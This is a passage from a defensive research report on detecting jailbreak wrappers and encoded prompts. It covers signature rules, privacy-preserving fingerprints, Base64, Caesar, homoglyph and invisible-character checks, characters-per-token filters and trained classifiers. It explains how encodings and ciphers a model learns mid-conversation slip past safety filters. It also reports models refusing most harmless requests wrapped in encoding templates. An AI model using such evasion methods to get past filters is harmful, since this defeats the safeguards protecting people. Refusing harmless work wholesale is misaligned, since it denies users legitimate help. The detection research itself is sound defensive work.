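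### Rules that combine several kinds of match

Security researcher Thomas Roccia created NOVA, an open-source tool that lets a defender combine these comparisons in one rule. The rule layout is based on YARA, a language malware analysts use to write rules for recognising malicious files. The tool's download page, fr0gger's *NOVA*, describes three kinds of match. Keywords are exact phrases or regular expressions. Semantic entries are short descriptions that NOVA compares with the prompt by meaning, each with its own threshold. The third kind is a question about the prompt that a language model answers. Each rule ends with a condition that specifies which matches must occur for the rule to flag the prompt.

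A rule for a role-play wrapper might contain a regular expression for a phrase about having no rules, the description "asks the assistant to play a character without restrictions" and a question for a language model, "Does this prompt use a role to cancel the assistant's rules?" The model can recognise the pattern even if the wording is new, but each question requires an extra model run. The question also has to be about the wrapper. The sample rule in Nova Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection* uses a question about whether the prompt attempts to bypass safety, and a model could easily answer yes because of a harmful payload.

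If a rule's condition accepts any one match, the semantic entry and the question to the model can catch reworded prompts that the keywords miss. If the condition also requires a keyword, these two checks only reduce false alarms, and a prompt without the keyword gets through. The security firm dogesec says NOVA rules still work when attackers reword a prompt, but its example rule requires several keywords as well as a semantic match or a yes from the model. That rule also sets its semantic threshold at 0.2, compared with 0.6 in NOVA's sample, so most of the precision has to come from the keywords.

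NOVA is still in beta. Its rule collection covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and hidden characters, and includes other rules based on the behaviour of particular hacking groups. Neither the collection nor NOVA's download page gives detection or false positive rates, so we can't tell from them how many wrapped bread questions the jailbreak rule would flag.

### Sharing signatures

Security teams routinely share indicators of compromise (IOCs), such as the addresses of malicious websites or the hashes of malicious files. Roccia wants them to share prompts too. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), on his SecurityBreak blog, he criticises an Anthropic report on the misuse of Claude for leaving out the attackers' prompts. He wrote NOVA rules for the cases in the report, but had to guess what the prompts looked like.

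Roccia (2026), in *How Cybercriminals (ab)use AI*, calls the shared patterns indicators of prompt compromise and lists four kinds:

- attempts to manipulate the model, including jailbreaks and prompt injection
- the use of ordinary model functions for harmful ends, such as writing malware
- suspicious patterns that recur across prompts, such as repeated phrases or a consistent format
- abnormal outputs from the model.

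Only manipulation and recurring patterns relate directly to wrappers. A prompt that openly asks for malware can be an indicator even if it has no wrapper, and most of the rules Roccia wrote from the Anthropic report target prompts like this. A shared collection of indicators therefore detects both wrappers and harmful requests, and a defender who wants only wrapper signatures has to separate those from the rest.

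The Nova Hunting project publishes its rules and connects them to PromptIntel, a catalogue of hostile prompts. dogesec converts each catalogue entry into STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information, so that ordinary security software can use it. The converted entry links the prompt to its author, any known malware or attackers, and an indicator that contains the whole NOVA rule. An earlier version matched the prompt's exact text, but dogesec changed this because any rewording broke the match. Filigran's *PromptIntel*, a connector for the OpenCTI threat intelligence platform, produces an exact-match indicator for every prompt and adds a NOVA indicator when a rule exists.

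Experience with YARA suggests that the number of shared rules can overstate how many are distinct. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) reports that grouping near-copies reduced 8.4 million rules in public collections to 94,400 distinct ones, an average of about 89 copies of each. Attackers can also read public prompt rules and see which wording to avoid.

Privacy is an obstacle when signatures come from real users. A company may run several chatbots and be barred by privacy rules from passing prompts between them, so a wrapper that one service has detected can go unnoticed on another for months. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose sharing a fingerprint instead of the text. Their system first replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. It then computes an embedding and reduces each number in it to a single bit, 1 if positive and 0 otherwise.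 Finally, it flips some bits at random, keeping each one with probability

*p* = *e*^α / (*e*^α + 1),

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718… and α controls the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. With α = 2, each bit has an 88% chance of staying as it was. Another service computes fingerprints of its own prompts and looks for any that differ from the shared one in only a few bits.

BinaryShield achieved an F1 score of 0.94 on sophisticated variants of known attacks, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older method of fingerprinting text. F1 combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct. In a larger test meant to resemble a company's traffic, BinaryShield linked related attacks with 79.2% accuracy, about 93% of what it achieved without the privacy step. But it fingerprints the whole prompt, so the payload affects the fingerprint. Replacing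 personal details removes a few differences between payloads, but the same wrapper would still tend to get different fingerprints with a question about bread and a question about tyres.

### Using a match to separate the payload

The detectors so far stop at recognising the wrapper, which leaves the wrapped bread question blocked. Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *RePD*, use the match to separate the wrapper from the payload and then judge the payload. Their system works in four steps:

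1. It compares the user's prompt with a database of known wrappers by embedding similarity and retrieves the closest one.
2. It inserts a random stored question into the retrieved wrapper, which produces a wrapped prompt whose two parts are already known.
3. It shows the chatbot this prompt and its correct separation as a worked example, and tells it to separate the user's prompt in the same way.
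4. The chatbot states the user's question by itself, then answers it or refuses.

If someone puts the bread question inside a role-play wrapper, the chatbot should write out the question, see that it is harmless and answer it. RePD therefore relies on recognising the wrapper, but the chatbot decides whether to answer by judging the request. A variant called RePD-M uses one model to extract the question and another to answer it.

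Wang and colleagues tested the system on eleven versions of open models from the Vicuna, Llama and Qwen families, all from 2023 and 2024. With RePD, attacks succeeded 5% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 31% to 97% with a simple reminder to behave safely. RePD-M reduced the range to 1% to 17%, but took about twice as long.

Part of the improvement comes from telling the chatbot to state the question first, which needs no database. Across the eleven models, attacks succeeded 18% of the time on average with this instruction alone and 6% with a retrieved example as well. The paper's text gives much higher rates for the same comparison, with a fall from 45% to 25% on Llama-2 and from 54% to 31% on Vicuna, so it is unclear how much retrieval helps.

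The test also favoured retrieval, because 72 of the database's 74 wrappers came from JailbreakChat, as did the fixed wrappers in the test. Attacks absent from the database succeeded slightly more often, though still less than 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the instruction to state the question, which works even when the retrieved example fits poorly. Attackers who know the procedure can adapt to it, so the researchers also vary the wording of the instructions at random.

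RePD's false positive rate is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues report an average of 8.2%, but their detailed results for RePD average about 4%. More importantly, the harmless prompts were 200 one-sentence questions written by ChatGPT, without wrappers, so the experiment does not test whether RePD would answer the wrapped bread question, where separating the payload should help most.

Speed is another drawback. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that RePD delays the first word of a response too much for services that need to reply quickly, because a large model has to reason about the wrapper before answering. Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from someone who worked on RePD. Wang and colleagues suggest first using a filter that needs less compute, so that RePD handles only suspicious prompts. RePD also requires the model to separate the payload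 from the wrapper, which may not be possible when the wrapper reshapes the payload.

### One text with many payloads

Every method described so far needs an example or description of the wrapper. A company that can see all its traffic might instead group near-duplicate prompts, find the text that stays constant within each group, and count how many payloads and accounts appear with it. If hundreds of unrelated accounts paste the same 300 words before different questions, those words may be a jailbreak that nobody has reported yet. Roccia includes recurring patterns among his indicators, and Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025), a summary of one of his articles, recommends tracking prompts that reappear across sessions.

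However, ordinary applications produce the same pattern. A recipe app may put the same instructions before every customer's question, and people share useful prompts for writing or homework just as they share jailbreaks. Some chat software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the same opening arrives with many different endings. Schelpe (2026, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) calculates that such exact repeats would make up about 80% of the text sent in 5,000 real conversations from WildChat. Schelpe works for a company that makes software for removing duplicates.

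Piet and colleagues found jailbreaks in under 0.3% of the WildChat conversations they used. If even 3% of harmless prompts repeat, these repeated prompts outnumber the jailbreaks by about ten to one, so blocking prompts simply because they repeat would mostly affect innocent users.

*Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that 66.8% of about 2.5 million image-generation prompts were near-duplicates of another prompt at a threshold of 0.8, even with exact copies excluded. Users who habitually repeated themselves wrote more than three quarters of these near-duplicates, so a lot of the repetition came from people adjusting their own prompts.

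Counting accounts could separate some of these cases. An app often sends all its requests through one account, and a person refining a prompt usually does too, while a wrapper from a public forum should arrive from many. But accounts and network addresses don't correspond exactly to people. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how WildChat users revise requests for stories, reports near-identical prompts from different network addresses. Some may have come from a shared source such as a Discord group, but according to the study, it is more likely that one person was using several networks, so it merges the addresses before counting users. Counting accounts also wouldn't distinguish a jailbreak from a story prompt shared on Discord, since both would arrive from many accounts.

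The payloads offer better evidence. A recipe app's inputs are nearly all about food, while a universal jailbreak may appear with questions about many unrelated subjects. Variety alone isn't enough to identify a jailbreak, since a general translation or summarising app also accepts text on any subject. A company could run a request classifier on the separated payloads and check what share it flags. A group with 300 flagged payloads out of 1,000 deserves a closer look, while one with only two is probably an ordinary template. Identifying a wrapper this way requires judging the requests, but once the company has a signature, it can recognise later uses without doing so. It could also test the extracted text directly on a model.

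There is little published evidence on how well a search for slot wrappers would work. TwinGate, a system by Sun and colleagues, links related requests without relying on accounts, because attackers can use several. It detects more than 76% of the harmful aims that attackers have split into innocent-looking questions, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. But it groups questions that share a purpose, while a search for slot wrappers has to group prompts with different purposes. Using many accounts would not hide a wrapper from a comparison of the texts, but nobody has reported detection and false positive rates for such a search on real traffic. Until those rates are known, repetition is better suited to choosing prompts for human review than to blocking them automatically.

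## How can encoded prompts be recognised?

Signatures match wording, so they have little to work with in an encoded prompt. For example, the same cipher turns a question about bread and a question about tyres into strings with no obvious resemblance. A defender can instead check the text's format, look for altered characters or measure its statistics, all without judging the payload. Another option is to decode the text and classify the result, which does require judging the payload.

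### Why a filter can miss what the model reads

Large models learn common encodings from their training data. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that modern models can read Morse code and classical ciphers such as the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Most filters were trained on plainly worded requests, so they classify the text as written, without decoding it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, call this difference between what the model and the filter can decode the decode gap.

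In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard, a widely used open filter, flagged 82% of harmful requests in plain English, but only 2.6% of them in Base64 and 4.8% in a Caesar cipher.

The model still has to be able to reverse the encoding. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could find indicators of compromise in program code. Most models could find indicators encoded in Base64, but almost none could find an encrypted one, even when the key was in the same code.

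### Format checks

Base64 uses 64 characters: capital and small letters, digits, and the signs + and /. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a detector, RLM-JB, that treats a text *x* as possible Base64 if

*n*(*x*) ≥ *N* and *b*(*x*) ≥ *δ*,

where *n*(*x*) is its length after tidying the spaces, *b*(*x*) is the share of its characters that belong to the Base64 alphabet, and *N* and *δ* are thresholds. It then tries to decode the text and keeps the original if that fails.

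The second step matters because ordinary letters are also in the Base64 alphabet. Without spaces, "How do I bake a white loaf?" has 21 characters, and all but the question mark are in that alphabet. The word "bake" is valid Base64 by itself, but it decodes to three bytes that do not form readable text.

Similar checks work for binary and for the percent signs and digits in web addresses, but not for a Caesar cipher, which uses ordinary letters and spaces. They also flag plenty of harmless material, since email attachments, security certificates and images embedded in web pages all use Base64.

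### Altered and invisible characters

Some wrappers change the characters in the payload but keep it readable to a person. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", though they look the same. *Data interference* (2025) calls such look-alikes homoglyphs. Unicode also contains invisible characters. One block of these, the tag characters, mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters. Several leading models read tag characters as text, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

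Normalisation converts such text to a standard form. The usual method, NFKC, replaces variants such as full-width letters with plain ones, but it treats Latin and Cyrillic letters as different. In a test on a detector of AI-written text, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that homoglyphs succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC. A defender therefore also needs a table of look-alikes. The procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) has five steps:

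1. Replace look-alike letters using the table.
2. Convert curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain characters.
3. Separate accents from letters and remove them.
4. Delete every character that Unicode classes as a format character, including the invisible ones.
5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

The best measurements again come from research on detectors of AI-written text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and then applied Unicode's NFKC normalisation. This exactly restored 97% of the texts that had contained zero-width characters. One detector had wrongly accused 98.5% of human authors of using AI when their texts contained these characters, and cleaning the texts reduced this to 1%. Unicode's full look-alike list replaced 98% of the altered characters, compared with 62% for the short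 table, but it made four of the nine detectors wrongly accuse more human authors whose texts had not been altered.

Normalisation by itself only makes the payload readable for a request classifier. To recognise the wrapper without relying on the payload, a defender can compare the text before and after normalisation, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends, and raise an alert if control or format characters have disappeared. The filter and the model should also receive the same cleaned text. If only the filter's copy loses its tag characters, the model may still process a message missing from that copy.

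Invisible characters also have innocent uses. *Institutional Books* (2026) notes that zero-width spaces mark possible word breaks in Thai, Khmer and other languages written without visible spaces. Persian uses a related character to control how letters join, and the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. Teachers can hide tag characters in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot. An alert is therefore more useful if it depends on which characters appear and where. A zero-width space is normal in a Thai sentence, but a long run of tag characters in an English question is hard to explain innocently.

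### Entropy and perplexity

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a text uses its characters:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the text made up of character *i*. A long random Base64 string approaches 6 bits per character, because all 64 characters are about equally common, while ordinary English has a little over 4.

Entropy cannot detect a Caesar cipher, however. The cipher replaces each letter with another but keeps the same set of frequencies, so neither *H* nor the entropy of letter pairs changes. A detector can instead compare each letter's frequency with its normal frequency in English, where "e" is the most common letter. In a cipher that moves each letter three places, "h" becomes the most common. *ACTS* (2026), a test of cipher identification, gives its statistical classifiers 25 to 30 measures of each text, including entropy, the entropy of longer sequences and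 signs of padding.

Programmers already use entropy to find passwords left in website code, but get many false alarms. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) lists hashed file names, Base64-encoded resources and deliberately scrambled library code among the causes, and recommends checking the surrounding text as well.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL(*x*) = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)],

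where *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. In 2023, researchers used this to catch jailbreaks that ended in machine-generated gibberish. *SafeDecoding* (2024) describes a typical version, which scored prompts with the small model GPT-2 and set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests.

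These filters do not help against fluent wrappers. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one filter checked 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, and its perplexity test flagged none of them. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) scored plain and encoded prompts with three small models in *Broken-Token* and found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate them, even though encoded text looks like gibberish. One likely reason is that some encodings are quite predictable, such as binary text, which is a long run of zeros and ones.

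Perplexity filters can also block harmless prompts. In the *DecipherGuard* experiments, a perplexity filter caught 29% of jailbreaks across ten types, most of which were not encodings. Yang and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of about 1%, but their combined scores imply that the filter flagged roughly a quarter of the safe prompts.

### Characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan propose a simpler test. A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a model reads it. During training, it joins strings that often occur together, so a common English word becomes a single token, while encoded text breaks into small pieces. Their filter calculates

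CPT(*x*) = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. The service has to tokenise every prompt anyway, so the test costs almost nothing.

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* uses the example sentence "tiktoken is great!", which GPT-4o's tokeniser, o200k_base, splits into six tokens ("t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!"). In Base64, the sentence becomes "dGlrdG9rZW4gaXMgZ3JlYXQh". The tokeniser always splits text between a lowercase letter and a capital that follows it, and between a letter and a digit. The encoded string has 12 such boundaries, so it needs at least 13 tokens.

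| Form | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 18 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Base64 | 24 | at least 13 | at most 1.85 | 4.0 |

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, but the number of tokens grows much faster than the length of the text. Zychlinski and Kainan's threshold for GPT-4o is 2.92 characters per token, so the plain sentence passes and its Base64 version does not. The plain sentence only just passes because "tiktoken" is an unusual word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives about four characters per token as the norm for English. In a longer example from *Broken-Token*, 613 characters of English took 128 tokens in plain text (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in a Caesar cipher (2.1 characters per token).

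Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. With four tokenisers, the filter distinguished plain from encoded prompts with at least 99.1% accuracy. For each tokeniser, accuracy was identical on every encoding except reversed text, which suggests that most errors were plain prompts that fell below the threshold. If so, the false positive rate was between about 0.4% and 1.2%. They seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing, so the error rate might be higher on new prompts.

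Other languages are a bigger problem for the filter. *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) reports that an older OpenAI tokeniser averages 4.9 characters per token for English, 1.4 for Arabic, 0.9 for Chinese and 0.8 for Bengali. With a threshold near 2.9, the filter would flag nearly all text in the last three languages.

Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is to run GPT-2's older tokeniser as well. It usually splits a Chinese or Arabic character into fragments, and each fragment decodes on its own to at least one meaningless character. The decoded fragments are therefore longer in total than the original text, while for text in Latin letters the two lengths are equal. This identifies text in another script, but it may not help with languages in Latin letters that tokenisers split into short tokens. Danish, for example, averaged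 only about 2.8 characters per token in two short samples, though newer tokenisers may handle it better.

Source code and mathematics also use many short tokens. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that single-byte tokens made up 18% of English web text, 31% of code and 36% of mathematics with the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, an open Chinese model.

A short encoded string in a long English prompt hardly affects the overall average, so Zychlinski and Kainan also suggest testing a sliding window of, say, five tokens. That would find the string, but it would probably also flag file hashes, product keys and formulas, and their results do not show how often this would happen.

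### Decoding, then classifying

A defender can judge the payload by reversing the encoding and passing the result to a request classifier. Yang and colleagues' system first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, a language the filter handles poorly, and if so translates it into English. Otherwise, it tries each possible Caesar shift until a language detector recognises English. A version of Llama Guard fine-tuned on 940 jailbreak prompts then classifies the text.

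| Encoding | Detection rate, original Llama Guard | Detection rate, full system |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Across all ten types of jailbreak, the decoder alone raised the detection rate from 58% to 76%, the extra training alone raised it to 92%, and both together raised it to 94%. Since the training used encoded jailbreaks, the filter may have learned to flag encoded text whatever it contains. From Yang and colleagues' scores, the false positive rate works out to about 0.1% with the decoder alone and 1.1% for the full system. But none of the 2,000 safe prompts was encoded, so these results don't show whether the system would flag a harmless question in Base64. Decoding added 38 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the Caesar cipher, to a check that took 333.

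Filters differ greatly in how many harmless requests they block once an encoded prompt is decoded. *Blind, Not Weak* treats text inside an image as another encoding. Filters that read only text blocked none of these requests until another model transcribed the image. Transcription raised Llama Guard 3's blocking rate by 70 percentage points on harmful requests and 9 on harmless ones. For WildGuard, another filter, the increases were 84 and 69 points. The harmless requests were chosen because they sound dangerous, so the increase would probably be smaller for everyday requests.

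Decoding also helps less when an attacker can choose among encodings. The researchers tried eleven encodings on each harmful request and counted the defence as broken if any succeeded. Against one of their two models, the attacker succeeded on 66% of requests with the best filter alone and 68% with the best combination of filter and decoder. Checking the text both before and after decoding lowered the success rate to 43% at best, but with most of the filters, more than 80% of the harmless requests were then refused.

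An attacker can also apply one encoding on top of another. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, suggests decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing, and scanning it after every step. The study did not test this method on nested encodings.

### An encoding with an instruction to obey it

An encoded string with an instruction to decode it and obey the contents is much rarer in innocent use than encoded text alone. For example, a programmer may paste Base64 from an error log and ask what it means. Encoding can also be a defence, and *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) encodes prompts to make prompt injection less effective.

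Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a service's prompts contain encoded text and 10 of those are jailbreaks. A detector that flags all encoded text is right 10% of the time. Now suppose 8 of the jailbreaks and 4 of the 90 harmless prompts also contain an instruction to obey the decoded text. A detector that flags only prompts with both features is right in 8 of 12 cases, or 67%. It misses two jailbreaks but flags 86 fewer harmless prompts. Requiring the instruction raises the share of flags that are correct whenever the instruction is more common in jailbreaks than in harmless prompts with encoded text.

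*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a filter for AI agents, makes this distinction in its examples. It labels a request to decode and execute a Base64 string as risky, and a request to decode and display one as harmless. The two strings also have different contents, so the pair does not isolate the effect of the instruction. RLM-JB, from the security company Silverfort, detects jailbreaks by splitting a long prompt into pieces and linking any role set-up, decoding instruction and payload it finds. Silverfort's *Introducing RLM-JB* reports a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 2% on a mixture of wrappers, but a language model wrote the harmless prompts, and Silverfort expects more false alarms in real use.

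Harmless requests can come with the same kind of instructions, and some models refuse most of them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmless requests in three forms: plain, inside a template that announced an encoding, and inside that template with homoglyphs. Llama 3.1 refused 10% of the plain requests, 83% with the template alone and 99% with the template and homoglyphs. Qwen2.5 refused 11%, 12% and 33%. Llama was therefore reacting mostly to the announcement, while Qwen was reacting mostly to the homoglyphs. In a test that used only harmful encoded requests, Llama's refusals would count as successes.

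### Encodings invented during a conversation

A decoder can reverse only the encodings its developers included. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that leading models can learn a new cipher during a conversation and that their safeguards weaken when they use it. Characters-per-token tests may still flag the text if the cipher produces unusual strings, but a code made of ordinary words could pass them. The user must first teach the model the code, so a detector that reads the whole conversation may recognise those instructions even if it cannot read the later messages.

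*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter outside a model can need an impractical amount of computation to catch harmful prompts or answers. This result applies to filters that have to recognise harmful content. Detecting only that a prompt is encoded is easier, but a detector that does this can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones.

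## Can a trained detector recognise wrappers it has not seen?

The detectors described so far rely on hand-written rules, such as a stored phrase or a threshold for characters per token. A trained classifier learns from examples which features of a prompt are associated with jailbreaks. It may catch a wrapper that nobody has described, but that depends on how closely the new wrapper resembles those in its training data.

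### Training on labelled prompts

To train a classifier, a developer collects prompts and gives each one a label *y*, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a harmless prompt. The classifier reads a prompt and outputs a probability *q* that it is a jailbreak. A loss function measures how wrong that is:

loss = −[*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)].

If the classifier gives a jailbreak a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, compared with 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, a little at a time, to reduce the average loss over all the examples.

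This procedure does not specify which part of the prompt the classifier should use. If every jailbreak in the training data combined the same role-play wrapper with the same question, the classifier could reduce its loss by learning the wrapper, the question or both. If it learned only the question, it would miss the wrapper when used with a different one. If each copy of the wrapper has a different question, no single question is a useful clue, because each appears only once while the wrapper's wording recurs.

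This is why Piet and colleagues put a different payload in each wrapper that lacked one. The payloads they added were all harmful, so a detector could still learn what harmful questions look like in general. A developer who wanted to detect only the wrapper could also put harmless questions, such as ones about bread, inside the wrappers and label those prompts 1.

### A detector that labels its own training data

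Piet and colleagues' main detector, the Continuous Detector, is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned to classify prompts. People label only the first month of data. After that, the current detector labels each week's new prompts. The researchers add the prompts and their labels to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and train a new detector for the following week.

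| Training | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter threshold, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, and having people label every prompt brought no further improvement. Piet and colleagues attribute this to wrappers changing only slightly from week to week, so that the old detector still labels them correctly and the new detector can learn the changes from those labels.

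They also tested PromptGuard, a ready-made jailbreak detector from Meta, which caught 86.9% at a 1% false positive rate. PromptGuard is much smaller and can process at most 512 tokens at once, so the researchers split longer prompts and used the highest score among the pieces. It also had not been trained on wrappers from this collection, whereas even the Continuous Detector without retraining had been trained on a month of them. The gap therefore reflects the value of recent, relevant examples as much as the difference between the two designs.

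### When self-labelling fails

Self-labelling reinforces the detector's existing classifications. Suppose the detector labels every prompt scoring above 0.5 as a jailbreak, and a new wrapper scores 0.6. Its prompts enter the training data as jailbreaks, and the retrained detector will probably score them higher. If the wrapper scores 0.4, its prompts enter as harmless examples, and the detector learns to classify them as harmless.

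The first detector therefore has to be good. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelling detector could not achieve a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3% it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on human labels. At 1% it caught 97.5%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained. Retraining monthly instead of weekly removed nearly all of the benefit at the 0.3% rate.

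Smaller models had similar trouble even with a full month of labels. At a 1% false positive rate, TinyLlama, about a third the size of the main detector, caught 99.7% with human labels but only 94.6% with its own. Selecting training data by uncertainty didn't help either. Retraining the main detector only on the half of the data where its predictions were least certain lowered its detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%.

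The Continuous Detector failed most seriously on wrappers of an entirely different kind. Piet and colleagues generated 24 strings with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN, two methods in which a program searches for text that makes a model comply. They combined each string with 50 harmful questions. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN. Retraining the detector on its own labels could not fix this, because it would have labelled most of these prompts harmless. A second system, which tests a suspected wrapper's effect on a model, caught far more of them.

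This failure suggests that the Continuous Detector was probably relying heavily on the wrappers. GCG leaves the harmful question in plain words and attaches a string to it, so a detector that had only learned to recognise harmful questions should have caught most of these prompts.

### How much was new each week

The 99.7% figure is the share of jailbreaks detected, not the share of new wrappers recognised. The simulation drew 3,000 of its roughly 3,900 jailbreaks from 74 of the 76 JailbreakChat wrappers, so most of the jailbreaks in a typical week probably put a new question in a wrapper the detector had already seen. Suppose a new wrapper accounts for seven of the 70 jailbreaks drawn from JailbreakChat in its first week. A detector that missed all seven but caught every later use would lose only about 0.2 percentage points over the whole period. The share of wrappers caught on their first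 appearance would be more informative, but Piet and colleagues do not report it.

The task may also have been easier because nearly all the jailbreaks came from different collections than the harmless prompts, so any difference in style between the collections could help the detector. The researchers also added a short connecting phrase between wrapper and payload in many of the JailbreakHub prompts, which may have been another clue.

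Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless prompts. Fomin measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source often gave away the answer. Fomin works for a company that sells security for AI agents, but the method is standard and easy for others to repeat.

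Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. An attacker who did know could change wrappers faster than weekly retraining could keep up with. The data are from 2023, and wrappers may change more from week to week now if people write new wording for each one, as FAR.AI's approach assumes.

### Leaving out one type of wrapper

A more direct test is to remove every example of one type of wrapper from the training data and see whether the detector still catches it. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) did this with BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. The data were jailbreaks and ordinary prompts collected by Shen and colleagues, plus 78 jailbreaks from another study. When the training data included every type of wrapper, BERT caught 98.3% of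 jailbreaks.

| Type left out of training | Detection rate on that type |
|---|---|
| Role-play as a character | 96% |
| Acting as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming a privileged mode | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Moral argument for breaking the rules | 92% |

The three types in the middle are closely related, so the training data still contained similar examples when one of them was left out. Moral arguments were the most distinct type, and BERT missed them more than any other type. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely a detector is to catch it.

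These types also share much of their vocabulary. The most frequent keywords in the jailbreaks included "openai", "character", "guidelines" and "morality". People who write a wrapper by hand often mention the chatbot, its developer and the rules it should ignore, whichever trick they use. A detector that learns this vocabulary from role-play wrappers can use it to recognise moral arguments, but a GCG string contains none of it. That would explain why BERT did well here while the Continuous Detector failed on GCG.

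The types were also not fully separated, because Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled only a few hundred examples by type, including ten moral arguments, and labelled the rest with classifiers that were just over 80% accurate. Some examples of the type they meant to leave out probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label.

### Do different jailbreaks look alike inside the model?

Two wrappers with no words in common might still affect a model in the same way. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. If all jailbreaks produced similar activations, a probe trained on some kinds of jailbreak would also detect the others.

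In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, a BlackboxNLP workshop paper, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 35 jailbreak methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on five open models to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. On methods in the training data, the best probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70%, and for many methods it was below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher only for a Mistral model without specific safety training, where it averaged about 75%. More complex probes had the same difficulty as linear ones.

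Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features inside the model. But their study doesn't show whether a detector can transfer to unseen wrappers, because its probes separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones, while a detector has to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Two methods could succeed for different reasons and still share a feature that no harmless prompt has.

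### Training without any wrappers

In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector of the same name only on unwrapped requests, both harmful and harmless. The detector then has to recognise harmful requests inside wrappers. It tries to strengthen the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in three stages.

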